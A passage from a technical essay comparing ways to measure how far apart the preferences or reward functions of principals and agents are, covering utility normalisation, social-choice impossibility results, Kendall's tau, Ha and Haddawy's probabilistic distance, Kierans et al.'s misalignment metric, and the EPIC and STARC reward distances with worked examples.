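They also give an argument from voting power. Suppose we know nothing about what the rest of the group wants, and we slightly increase one member's weight. The chance that this reverses the group's choice between two options is proportional to the gap between that member's utilities for them. The member's gain from the reversal is also that gap, so the expected gain is proportional to the gap squared. Summing the squared gaps over all pairs of options gives a multiple of the variance. If we count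 only the chance of changing the decision, the argument supports equalising the average gap instead of the variance.

### Where the two rules disagree

Suppose Vera and Omar are choosing between six restaurants. Vera cares only whether a restaurant serves vegetarian food. Omar has one favourite, hates another, and finds the remaining four mediocre.

| Restaurant | Vera | Omar | Sum on 0–1 scales | Sum with equal variances |
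|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vegetarian restaurant, which Omar hates | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.21 |
| Two vegetarian restaurants | 1 | 0.3 | **1.3** | 0.78 |
| Two without vegetarian food | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −1.22 |
| Omar's favourite, without vegetarian food | 0 | 1 | 1 | **1.09** |

Under range normalisation, they go to a vegetarian restaurant that Omar finds mediocre, and under variance normalisation, they go to Omar's favourite. Vera's utilities are all at the two ends of her scale, so they have a high variance for their range, and equalising the variances shrinks her preferences relative to Omar's. Omar's favourite seems like the wrong choice if Vera will have nothing to eat there.

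MacAskill and colleagues describe a case with the opposite lesson. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in an absolutist theory that forbids all lies. A murderer is at the door, and she could save her family by lying. If both theories are scaled from 0 to 1, a lie is as bad under the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the utilitarian one. She must therefore tell the truth, even if her confidence in the absolutist theory is only 0.000001%.

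Adding a seemingly irrelevant option can also change what either rule picks. If a second branch of Omar's favourite opens, his variance rises, so the equal-variance rule scales down his utilities and switches to a vegetarian restaurant. Duplicates don't affect the 0–1 rule, but extreme options do. Suppose a new restaurant opens that Omar finds mediocre and Vera likes less than the other non-vegetarian ones, by the same margin that she likes those less than the vegetarian ones. Neither would choose it, but it halves the gap between Vera's other options on the 0–1 scale, and the rule now picks Omar's favourite.

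Normalising over only the two options under discussion doesn't help, because each person then gives 1 to one option and 0 to the other, and the sum becomes a majority vote. If three people rank three options CBA, ACB and BAC, majorities prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C, which is a cycle. It is better to fix the scales once, over a broad set of options, although whoever chooses that set still has some power over the result.

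### Comparing preferences and comparing gains

Restaurants and moral theories pull our intuitions in different directions partly because we bring in outside information about what is at stake. A normalisation cannot supply that information. Suppose there is one painkiller and two patients, one with a migraine and one with a mild headache, and each cares only about getting it:

| Outcome | Migraine patient | Headache patient |
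|---|---|---|
| Migraine patient gets the pill | 1 | 0 |
| Headache patient gets the pill | 0 | 1 |
| Nobody gets the pill | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is −0.5, an angle of 120°. This correctly describes how their preferences over these lotteries differ, and it would be the same if the patients swapped ailments. Under either normalisation, the sum of their utilities is the same whichever patient gets the pill, but most people would give it to the migraine patient.

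The choice of units doesn't affect the angle between two utility functions, but when we add gains, the ratio between the units determines who gets the pill. We can't learn that ratio from either patient's choices among these lotteries. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that treating differences on the 0–1 scale as comparable gains is a normative judgment. It treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, whether or not they do.

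That judgment can be reasonable. A committee might give its members equal say to stop one person with very intense preferences from dominating, even if it believed the intensity was real. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish this use of equal say from a claim about how people's utilities actually compare, and from a convention adopted because there is no fact about how they compare. They disagree with each other about whether equal say bears on the actual comparison.

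Harsanyi thought his theorem supported utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem describe preferences over lotteries and needn't be proportional to well-being. If each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, the theorem's sum is 4.5 when two people each have 5 units of well-being and 3.2 when one has 10 and the other has none. Total well-being is 10 in both cases. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that Harsanyi needs a further premise linking utility to well-being. As a fallback, Harsanyi argued that a consistent group must act *as if* it compared people's gains. The group's weights do express such a comparison, but they describe its policy rather than how much anyone benefits.

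### What the angle implies for a compromise

We can still calculate what share of its own best result each party gets from a compromise, because that compares each party only with itself. The calculation is especially simple if the attainable options form a ball.

Suppose the principal and the agent can influence which of A, B, C and D happens but can't control it. Each outcome starts with a 25% chance. They can shift these probabilities in any direction, as long as the squares of the four changes add up to at most 0.05. The attainable probabilities form a ball around the starting point.

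A shift changes a party's expected utility by the inner product of the shift and the party's utility vector, which is their lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. Each party therefore gains most from the largest possible shift along its own vector. For the principal, this shift gives probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and raises its expected utility from 0 to 1. If the shift follows the agent's vector instead, the principal gets cos *θ* times its best gain, where *θ* is the angle between the two parties' vectors. An even compromise maximises the sum of the parties' variance-normalised utilities. Its shift lies halfway between the two vectors, at an angle of *θ*/2 to each, so each party gets cos(*θ*/2) times its best gain.

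In the running example, the principal gets 0.6 if the agent's goal is optimised and 0.89 under the compromise, with probabilities of about 36%, 36%, 14% and 14%. The same calculation works for any angle:

| Angle | Gain if the other party's goal is optimised | Average gain if a coin flip decides whose goal to optimise | Gain from an even compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 53° | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
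| 90° | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Two parties whose goals are at right angles can each get 71% of their best gain, even though neither would gain anything from the other's success. A ball's surface is nearly flat close to any point, so moving a little way from your own optimum loses you much less than it gives the other party. The relative advantage over taking turns is larger with more parties. If 100 parties have goals at right angles to one another, an even compromise gives each of them 10% of its best gain (1/√100), whereas optimising one goal drawn at random gives each an average of 1%. The parties may still fail to agree on the compromise.

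These figures depend on the ball. If the agent can pick an outcome directly, as it did earlier, the principal gets 1 out of a possible 3, or 0.33 instead of 0.6. No outcome then combines most of what is good about A with most of what is good about B, so the best even compromise is a coin flip between them, which gives each party an average of 2, or 0.67 instead of 0.89.

Two parties can also have to give up less when they choose from a short list of options than when they choose from the ball. The utility functions (2, 1, −1, −2) and (2, −3, 1, 0) are at a right angle, but both parties' favourite is the first outcome. If they can choose it, neither has to give up anything.

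With few options, a weighted sum may also be unable to select the compromise that people have in mind. Suppose one option gives two parties utilities of (1, 0), another gives (0, 1), and a middle option gives (0.4, 0.4). Whatever the weights, at least one of the extreme options scores half the total weight or more, while the middle option scores only 0.4 of it. The forum post *Total utilitarianism is fine* explains that a weighted sum can single out a compromise only where the boundary of the attainable utilities bulges outward. A rule that maximises the smaller of the two utilities would pick the middle option from these three. But if the parties can flip a coin between the extremes, each gets 0.5 on average, so the middle option is no longer efficient.

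### When no continuous compromise exists

The table shows no gain from compromise at 180° because the two normalised arrows cancel out, leaving no halfway direction to choose. Close to 180°, a small change in one agent's preferences can almost reverse the group's. With three outcomes, the possible preferences form a circle. If Alice is at 0° and Betty is at 179°, the halfway point is 89.5°. If Betty moves to 181°, the shorter way round is on the other side, and the halfway point jumps to 270.5°.

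One might look for a cleverer rule that avoids the jump. Chichilnisky (1980), in *Social choice and the topology of spaces of preferences*, founded a line of work showing that none exists. On a circle, or on a sphere of any higher dimension, no rule for combining preferences has all of these properties:

- It is continuous, so small changes in members' preferences produce small changes in the group's.
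- It is anonymous, so swapping members' preferences makes no difference.
- It respects unanimity, so if all members have the same preferences, the group has them too.

We can see why on the circle by holding Alice still and moving Betty once around it. If the rule is continuous, the group's preference returns to where it started after going around some whole number of times, *n*. By anonymity, moving Alice around while Betty stays still also takes the group around *n* times, so moving first one and then the other takes it around 2*n* times. We can gradually change this trip into one in which both move together. The number of turns stays at 2*n*, because a whole number can't change gradually. But when both move together they always agree, so the group must move with them and go around exactly once. Then 2*n* = 1, which is impossible for a whole number *n*.

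*Topological aggregation, the twin paradox and the no show paradox* (2016) shows that, on the sphere, a continuous rule can't rule out the no-show paradox, in which a member gets a better result by staying away.

A rule with all three properties can exist if the possible preferences are restricted. Chichilnisky and the economist Geoffrey Heal showed that, essentially, such a rule exists if and only if the space of possible preferences is contractible, meaning that it can be continuously shrunk to a point. Candeal, Chichilnisky and Induráin (1997), in *Topological aggregation of preferences*, proved the corresponding result for a continuum of people. *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (2026) extends a related necessary condition to rankings of a finite list of options.

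Half of a sphere is contractible, unlike the whole sphere. If everyone is certain to prefer A to D, for example, all the possible arrows lie in one half of the sphere. Their sum then gives A a higher utility than D, so it can never be zero, and averaging the normalised arrows works without jumps.

Even without such agreement, the jump is less serious than it looks. When Alice and Betty are 179° apart, the sum of their normalised arrows has a length of only 0.02, compared with 2 when they agree. The sum changes smoothly as Betty's arrow turns, passing through zero at 180°. A small change looks like a reversal only when we rescale this tiny vector to full length, and so insist that the group has definite preferences.

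## Similarity as the chance of disagreement

The angle depends on utilities, which have to be elicited one lottery at a time. It is often easier to count the pairs of outcomes that two parties rank differently. In the running example, the principal and the agent rank four of the six pairs the same way and two in opposite ways. Kendall's tau, which Maurice Kendall developed in 1938, is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. Here it is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Rescaling a utility function leaves its ranking unchanged, so tau needs no normalisation.

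Other ways of comparing rankings can lead to different conclusions. Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each option moves between two rankings. Ha and Haddawy, in *Toward Case-Based Preference Elicitation*, compare it with counting the pairs on which two rankings disagree, using the example of a night out in Milwaukee. Xaviera likes the blues pub best, then a film, then basketball. Yvette likes basketball best, then the pub, then a film. Zelda's ranking is the reverse of Xaviera's. Under the footrule, Yvette and Zelda are both at the maximum distance from Xaviera. Counting pairs puts Yvette closer, because she shares Xaviera's preference for the pub over a film, while Zelda disagrees with Xaviera on every pair.

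Tau ignores choices between lotteries, so the two travellers have a tau of 1. This means tau can miss a lot of disagreement. The two people with 101 outcomes, one of whom cared only about the best and the other only about the worst, rank 4% of the pairs differently, even if we count pairs where only one of them is indifferent. But they would disagree about half the time when choosing between random lotteries over those outcomes.

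### Random pairs of lotteries

*Similarity of personal preferences* (Ha and Haddawy, 2003) extends the counting of pairs to lotteries. Its probabilistic distance is the chance that two agents rank a randomly drawn pair of options differently, where the options can be outcomes or lotteries. To draw a lottery over three cities, one cuts the interval from 0 to 1 at two random points and uses the lengths of the three pieces as the probabilities.

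If two agents have the same favourite and the same least favourite among three outcomes, and their utilities for the middle outcome are *α* and *β* on the 0–1 scale, their probabilistic distance is |*α* − *β*|/3. The travellers, with utilities of 0.75 and 0.1 for Bangkok, disagree on about 22% of random pairs of lotteries. (Ha and Haddawy's earlier paper gives 1/9 for middle utilities of 1/2 and 2/3, but the correct value is 1/18.) The probabilistic distance here is also a third of the distance along the edges of the cube in Durand and colleagues' counterexample, which gives that distance a practical meaning.

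The probabilistic distance satisfies the triangle inequality. If Ann and Cat rank a pair differently, Ben must disagree with at least one of them about that pair. The chance that Ann and Cat disagree therefore can't exceed the chance that Ann and Ben disagree plus the chance that Ben and Cat do.

Published values for outcomes can be on a different scale, because Ha and Haddawy draw the two options independently. The same option can then come up twice, and nobody disagrees about that pair. As a result, the principal and the agent disagree with a chance of 4/16 instead of 2/6. Dividing the number of ordered pairs they disagree about by *n*(*n* − 1) instead of *n*² restores the usual scale.

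### When preferences are only partly known

The measure needs only preferences, so it can work with incomplete ones. Ha and Haddawy list every complete ranking that fits what is known about each person, then average the distance over all pairings of one person's possible rankings with the other's. Suppose Xaviera ranks A above B above C, and all we know about Yvette is that she prefers A to B. Her ranking could be ABC, ACB or CAB, which disagree with Xaviera's on zero, one and two of the three pairs. The average distance is 1/3, and the range from 0 to 2/3 reflects how much we don't know about Yvette's preferences.

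This average isn't a true distance, because it can be positive for two people about whom we know exactly the same things. That seems right, because if we know nothing about two strangers, their expected chance of disagreement is one half, so it would be odd to call them identical.

There are often too many rankings to check one by one. Fifty films can be ranked in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways when no preferences are known, and even counting the rankings that fit a set of known preferences is in a class of problems that computer scientists consider very hard. Ha and Haddawy therefore use a random sample of rankings. They start from any ranking that fits the known preferences, repeatedly pick two neighbouring options, and sometimes swap them if those preferences allow it. After enough steps, every ranking that fits is almost equally likely. The number of steps needed grows roughly with the cube of the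 number of options, so doubling the options takes a little over eight times as many steps. A well-chosen question can also rule out many rankings. If half of the 50 films are action films and half are dramas, asking which genre someone prefers can settle 625 of the 1,225 pairs.

For lotteries, each answer restricts the possible utility functions to one side of a plane, and the ones that satisfy every answer form a cone. A random walk inside that cone produces the sample. Ha, Haddawy and Miyamoto (2001) tried this in *Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II*, using data from an earlier psychology experiment in which students considered 42 gambles on how long they would live. In a typical question, students said how many years for certain would be as good as an even chance of living one more year or ten. Comparing the 38 students who completed the task took about half an hour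 on a computer of the time.

Only 3 of the 38 students gave answers that fit any utility function on which a longer life is never worse. For the others, Ha and colleagues added the answers in random order for as long as some utility function still fit. For most of the students, the distances are therefore based on only a consistent subset of their answers.

There is some evidence that the distances are meaningful anyway. For each student, Ha and Haddawy checked which of two others was closer, both by probabilistic distance and by average willingness to take risks. The two methods agreed in 72% to 80% of cases. Ha and Haddawy compare this with 33% for a random measure, but with only two candidates a random measure should agree half the time, so their comparison overstates the result.

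They also report that a film recommender built on the probabilistic distance outperformed GroupLens, a system that used the Pearson correlation between users' ratings. But GroupLens also combined the ratings of many users, whereas the film recommender relied on the single most similar user, so we can't credit the improvement to the distance alone.

### The angle as a chance of disagreement

The chance of disagreement between two utility functions is closely related to the angle between them. An agent prefers to switch from one lottery to another when the vector of changes in probability has a positive inner product with its utility vector.

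Now suppose that the difference points in a uniformly random direction. Only its component in the flat plane containing the two utility vectors affects either agent's choice, and by symmetry that component also points in a uniformly random direction. The directions that the principal likes cover a half-circle centred on its vector, and those that the agent likes cover a half-circle centred on the agent's. If the angle between the vectors is *θ*, one half-circle is the other turned by *θ*, so they fail to match in two wedges of *θ* each. The chance of landing in a wedge is 2*θ*/360°, and therefore

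chance of disagreement = *θ*/180°

For the principal and the agent, the chance of disagreement is 53°/180°, or about 0.30. If we instead draw both lotteries uniformly, as Ha and Haddawy do, not every direction is equally likely, and the chance is 0.28. For the travellers, the two methods give 0.23 and 0.22.

Computer scientists use this relationship to compare long vectors with little computation. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024), a textbook, describes a method from Charikar (2002) that stores only which side of some random planes each vector lies on. *Large-Scale Distributed Learning via Private On-Device Locality-Sensitive Hashing* (2023) gives the variance of the resulting estimate. We can use it to work out how many questions we would need to estimate the angle between two agents without asking for a utility. If the principal and the agent each made the same 400 random choices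 between lotteries, the share of choices on which they differed, multiplied by 180°, would estimate the angle between them with a standard error of about 4°.

A count of disagreements treats a near-tie like a disaster. To see how much this matters, take the gap between the principal's utilities for two lotteries as its stake in the choice, and add up the stakes over all random pairs. The share that comes from pairs on which the agent disagrees is (1 − cos *θ*)/2, the square of the Pearson distance:

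| Angle | Share of choices on which they disagree | Share of the principal's stakes in those choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 6% | 0.8% |
| 53° | 30% | 20% |
| 90° | 50% | 50% |
| 180° | 100% | 100% |

When the angle is small, the two parties disagree mostly about lotteries between which both are nearly indifferent. This is reassuring only if the choices they face vary in every direction. The two politicians who both dread nuclear war disagree about roughly one random pair of lotteries in 180, but they disagree every time if the lotteries carry the same risk of war and differ only in the budget.

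### Random pairs of agents

In a larger group, we can also pick the two agents at random. Ann, Ben and Cat, the friends choosing a film, have angles of 60°, 60° and 120° between them, so their chances of disagreement are 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. Two of the friends picked at random would disagree about a random choice 44% of the time.

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, build a measure for mixed populations of people and AI systems on the same idea, which they adapt from a model of public controversy. It describes collective alignment, the similarity of several parties' preferences to one another. Instead of utility functions, it uses goals, and each agent has at most one goal in each "problem area", such as grocery shopping. Every pair of goals has a conflict value *c* from 0 (fully compatible) to 1 (mutually exclusive), and every agent gives the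 area a weight *w* from 0 to 1 for its importance. For *n* agents, the misalignment in one area is

*M* = Σ *c*(*g*ᵢ, *g*ⱼ) √(*w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ) / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2]

where the sum runs over all pairs of different agents. Overall misalignment is the plain average over the areas. Keeping the areas separate lets the model describe two agents who are allies on one issue and opponents on another.

One of their examples involves a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying (weight 0.6), the retailer wants to move inventory (0.7), and the recommender maximises the value of the basket (1.0).

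| Pair | Conflict | √(*w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.25 |

The average of the products is 0.42. For groceries, where every conflict is 0.1, misalignment is 0.09. Overall misalignment is 0.26. Kierans and colleagues chose the weights and conflicts themselves, so the agreement with intuition they report tests the formula but not the inputs.

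Kierans and colleagues also simulated populations of up to 1,000 agents. When all goals were mutually exclusive, all weights were 1, and agents got their goals at random, misalignment settled near (*G* − 1)/*G* for *G* goals, because two random agents have a 1/*G* chance of sharing a goal. That gives 0.5 for two goals, 0.67 for three and 0.75 for four, however many problem areas there are. Misalignment was highest when the goals were evenly spread. For two goals split 90–10, their misalignment formula gives 0.18. They describe (*G* − 1)/*G* as an upper bound, but their formula exceeds it in small populations. For example, two agents with opposed goals score 1, compared with 0.5 for a thousand agents split evenly between the same goals.

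Kierans and colleagues' most detailed case comes from CARLA, a driving simulator, in which an autonomous vehicle unexpectedly meets a pedestrian. The eight problem areas are events that a CARLA driving challenge penalises, such as collisions and running a red light. Avoiding a collision with a pedestrian has a weight of 0.50 for the vehicle and 0.99 for the pedestrian. The vehicle's other weights run from 0.20 to 0.40, and the pedestrian's from 0.01 to 0.15. Both the vehicle and the pedestrian want to avoid all eight events, so Kierans and colleagues had to assume that the two conflict over *how* to avoid them.

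Even with that conflict set to its maximum, misalignment was low for almost every mix of 1,000 vehicles and pedestrians. The formula gives about 0.11 for an even split, compared with 0.50 if every weight is 1. Kierans and colleagues attribute the low scores to the low weights, but the averaging also contributes. The collision with a pedestrian scores 0.35 by itself, and averaging it with the other seven areas lowers the result. Adding eight more areas that nobody cares about would halve the overall score without making the encounter safer.

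Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that the model also leaves out power. Every agent is equally likely to be in the random pair. If the retailer has a million customers with the same goal, almost every pair consists of two customers, and misalignment over household goods falls from 0.42 to nearly zero, although the recommender treats each customer as before. The model could draw powerful agents more often, but they advise against unequal selection because they want the model to help align AI fairly. The model also leaves out synergies, so two agents who help each other score the same as two who never interact.

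The weights are a poor substitute for the intensity of preferences because they measure how much an agent cares about an area, but not how much it would lose under each possible outcome. Multiplying them also makes the misalignment zero whenever one agent is indifferent, however much the other cares. If a factory's owner doesn't care at all about the river and the people downstream care as much as possible, the misalignment between them is zero no matter how much the factory pollutes the water.

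## Distances between reward functions

The measures described so far compare utilities for whole outcomes. But a delivery robot makes a sequence of decisions, and its designers usually score each step with a reward function. Two reward functions can differ in almost every number and still make exactly the same behaviour optimal, while others match in almost every number but make opposite behaviours optimal.

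### Tasks with many steps

The standard model of a sequential task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. A reward function gives a number *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ by taking action *a*. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. Later rewards count for less, by a discount *γ* between 0 and 1, so the return of a policy *π* is

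*J*(*π*) = expected value of *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*. An optimal policy has the highest return, and a principal's regret is now a loss of return.

This fits the earlier framework if we treat a whole path through the states, called a trajectory, as an outcome. The trajectory's utility is its discounted total reward, and choosing a policy means choosing a lottery over trajectories. But *STARC* points out that not every lottery is available, because the environment limits where an agent can go.

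Suppose a robot can be at the depot, on the road or with the customer. In each state it can stay or move to the next one, and the next state after the customer is the depot. It earns 10 for going from the road to the customer and nothing for any other move. The discount factor is 0.9.

### Different rewards, same preferences

Now give each state an arbitrary number *Φ*(*s*), called its potential, and change the reward for every move to

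*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γΦ*(*s*′) − *Φ*(*s*)

This change is called potential shaping. If the road has a potential of 20 and the other two states have 0, the rewards become:

| Move | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to road | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Road to customer | 10 | −20 | −10 |
| Customer to depot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
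| Stay on the road | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Stay with the customer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two robots described here each get the same return under the original and shaped reward functions, even though the shaped one seems to penalize deliveries and its correlation with the original over these six moves is −0.59. A robot that starts at the depot and always goes on has a return of 33.2 under both. One that drives onto the road and stays there has a return of 0 under the original. Under the shaped version, it gets 18 for setting out and then loses 2 a step forever. Those losses have a discounted total of 18, so its return is also 0.

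Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. This holds for any potential because the shaping terms cancel along a trajectory. The first step adds *γΦ*(*s*₁) − *Φ*(*s*₀), the second adds *γ*²*Φ*(*s*₂) − *γΦ*(*s*₁), and so on. Only −*Φ*(*s*₀) remains, and the policy doesn't affect the starting state. Gleave and colleagues add that any other term added to the reward will, for some reward function and environment, make every originally optimal policy suboptimal.

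Gleave and colleagues tried comparing the total rewards of whole trajectories. This avoids the problem if every trajectory starts in the same state, because shaping then shifts all the totals by the same constant. With two possible starting states, shaping can shift the totals by different amounts, and a large enough potential can make any two reward functions look almost identical or almost opposite.

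### Removing the shaping

Gleave and colleagues' own distance, called EPIC (for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes the shaping before comparing anything. First choose a distribution over states and one over actions. Let *m*(*s*) be the average reward for leaving *s* when the action and the next state are random draws from these distributions, and let *m̄* be the average of *m*(*s*) over the states. The adjusted reward is

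*C*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γm*(*s*′) − *m*(*s*) − *γm̄*

Raising a state's potential lowers both the reward for any given transition out of it and the average reward over such transitions by the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels the change. The term *γm*(*s*′) cancels the effect of the next state's potential, and the last term centres the result.

For the robot's trip from the road to the customer, with every state equally likely, the original reward function gives 10 + 0 − 3.33 − 1 = 5.67. The shaped one gives −10 + 5.4 + 10.67 − 0.4, which is also 5.67. The two functions also give equal values for the other moves.

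The second step is to take the Pearson distance between the two adjusted reward functions, with each transition weighted by a coverage distribution. For the robot's two reward functions, this distance is zero. EPIC doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities, and the averages include moves the robot can't make, such as going straight from the depot to the customer. Gleave and colleagues designed it this way because a move that is impossible during training may become possible later.

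"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" gives an example of two reward functions on a small grid with an EPIC distance of 0.27. If the agent always moves where it intends to, both have the same optimal policy. If the floor is slippery, one of them makes it worth accepting a penalty of 1 to stay away from a cliff where the penalty for falling is 4. Watching an agent on a dry floor wouldn't reveal this difference, but the EPIC distance does.

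Gleave and colleagues also prove a bound on regret. If an agent optimises *R*₂ when its principal wants *R*₁, the regret is at most

16*K* × ‖*R*₁‖ × EPIC distance / (1 − *γ*)

where ‖*R*₁‖ is the overall size of the principal's reward function. *K* measures how badly the coverage distribution neglects the transitions that the two optimal policies make. If one of them makes some transition with probability 1/2 and the coverage distribution gives it only 1/100, *K* must be at least 50. With uniform coverage of the robot's three states and two actions, *K* can be 18, and the distance gets multiplied by 2,880 times the size of the reward function. The bound guarantees that regret vanishes as the distance goes to zero, but it is too loose to give a useful figure for most distances above zero.

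### Testing EPIC in a maze

Gleave and colleagues tested how well the distance predicts performance in a simulated maze, where an agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They used four methods to learn reward functions from data generated with the true reward function, then trained new policies on each learned function. They repeated the training in a second maze with the wall moved. They also wrote a reward function called Mirage to make the measure fail. It equals the true reward function except near a spot far from the goal, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal.

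| Reward function | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert policy | Distance, mixture | Return, first maze | Return, second maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
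| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The three distance columns use coverage from an agent moving at random, an expert, and a mixture of the two. Among the learned reward functions, EPIC separates the two good ones from the two bad ones under every coverage, even for a maze not used to learn them. It is less reliable for finer distinctions. The reward function learned from preferences is always further from the true reward than the one learned from labels, but training on it gave better results in the second maze, better even than training on the true reward.

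Mirage is more worrying because it is far closer to the true reward function than any learned reward function when distance is measured on an expert's moves, yet it leads to some of the worst results. The random agent and the expert both visit the misleading spot too rarely for the error to show up in the measured distance, but an agent trained on Mirage heads directly there. A low error on the training or test data doesn't rule this out, because optimising a reward function moves the agent into states that were rare in the data. Measuring on the mixture of the two does reveal the problem, since the expert gets round the wall and the random agent then strays from the path, but a team facing a new task may not have an expert to include.

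EPIC did better than the alternatives that Gleave and colleagues tried. On a simpler task, it gave equivalent reward functions a distance below 0.001, while comparing the total rewards of whole trajectories gave one equivalent pair a distance of 0.56. A third method, which searches for the shaping and scale that bring two reward functions closest together, gave an equivalent pair a distance of 0.58 and took 31 hours to produce one chart, compared with less than two hours for EPIC.

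### Soundness and completeness

The EPIC bound compares regret with the size of the reward function, but a principal would want to know how regret compares with the gap between the best and worst possible returns. If that gap is 2 units, a policy that loses 2 units of return is as bad as possible, however large the individual rewards are. *STARC*, by Joar Skalse, EPIC's lead author Adam Gleave and others, therefore measures regret against this gap.

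It defines two properties that a distance *d* should have in a given environment. The first is soundness. Suppose an agent switches from policy *π*₁ to *π*₂, and *R*₂ rates the new policy at least as highly as the old one. The distance is sound if there is a constant *U* such that, for all reward functions and all such switches,

*J*₁(*π*₁) − *J*₁(*π*₂) ≤ *U* × (max *J*₁ − min *J*₁) × *d*(*R*₁, *R*₂)

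The left side is the principal's loss from the switch. A small distance then guarantees a small loss from any switch that the agent's reward function favours, even if the agent never finds an optimal policy.

The second property, completeness, sets a lower bound on the worst-case loss. There must be a positive constant *L* such that, for any two reward functions, at least one such switch loses *L* × (max *J*₁ − min *J*₁) × *d*(*R*₁, *R*₂) or more. Without completeness, the distance could be large even when no such switch loses much.

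EPIC has neither property. To see why it isn't sound, suppose the principal's reward function assigns 1,000 to going straight from the depot to the customer, which the robot can't do, and 10 to a delivery from the road. The agent's reward function is the same except that it assigns −10 to a delivery from the road. With all transitions weighted equally, the EPIC distance between them is only 0.009, because the 1,000 they share is so much larger than the values they disagree on. Yet the robot never delivers anything, and the principal gets none of the reward it could have had. This doesn't violate the EPIC bound, because the bound grows with the size of the reward function, which the 1,000 increases. Nobody would write such a number by hand, but a learned reward function produces a value for every transition, including the ones that never happen.

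Leaving impossible moves out of the coverage distribution raises the distance only to 0.013, because EPIC's averages still include them. In 2022, Blake Wulfe and colleagues proposed DARD, a distance that addresses this by drawing the next states in those averages from the environment's real transition probabilities. According to *STARC*, DARD doesn't fully solve the problem. For example, in an environment with three states in a loop, where every action leads to the next state, two reward functions can be zero on every possible move and differ only on impossible ones. All policies then have a return of zero under both reward functions, but the DARD distance between them can be positive.

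EPIC isn't complete either. Suppose a robot earns reward only for pressing a button, after which a light turns green or red. One reward function gives 1 for green and 0.1 for red, and another gives 0.1 for green and 1 for red. The robot can't influence the colour, so both functions just reward pressing the button, and they rank all policies the same way in every environment. Their EPIC distance is still positive, because EPIC removes differences due to shaping but not this kind of irrelevant difference.

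### How STARC distances work

Skalse and Abate (2023) showed that two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment if and only if one can be turned into the other by shaping, positive rescaling, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its expected reward. A STARC distance removes these three kinds of difference in three steps.

The first is to canonicalise, which means replacing each reward function with a standard representative that is the same for all versions differing by shaping or by moving reward between results. One way to do this is to pick any fixed policy, work out the return *V*(*s*) it would get from each state, and replace the reward for each move with the expected value of

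*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) − *V*(*s*) + *γV*(*s*′)

This is how much better the move is than what the fixed policy would have done. If the delivery robot's fixed policy is "always stay", then under the shaped reward function, staying on the road forever is worth −20 and staying anywhere else is worth 0. The reward for setting out becomes 18 − 0 − 18 = 0, and the reward for a delivery becomes −10 + 20 + 0 = 10, so we recover the original reward function exactly.

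The next step is to normalise each result by dividing it by its size, which could be its length as a vector or the gap between its best and worst returns. The final step is to measure how far apart the two results are, for example by the straight-line distance or angle between them.

*STARC* proves that every distance built this way is both sound and complete, and that any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors. The reason is geometric. For each policy, we can list how often it makes each move, discounting later moves. The policy's return is the inner product of this list and the reward function. The lists for all policies form a solid with flat faces, and only the part of a reward function that lies along this solid affects which policy is better. A STARC distance between two reward functions is equivalent, up to constant factors, to the angle between their parts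 along the solid. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* uses an angle of this kind.

These guarantees require a STARC distance to be specific to one environment. Gleave and colleagues had noted that no distance could be complete for all environments. In a world where every action leads to a random state, all policies do equally well and regret is always zero, whatever the reward functions. The constants in the guarantees also depend on the environment, and the theorems don't give their values. One factor in the proof of soundness is 1/(1 − *γ*), which is 100 when the discount is 0.99.

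### How well the distances track regret

*STARC* also compares 223 ways of measuring distance on 49,152 pairs of reward functions, in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The regret in this test is the average of what each reward function loses when an agent optimises the other, as a share of the gap between its best and worst returns. These are the correlations between distance and regret when both the normalisation and the final distance use ordinary Euclidean length:

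| Method | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| STARC | 0.856 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| No removal of shaping | 0.618 |
| STARC without normalisation | 0.146 |

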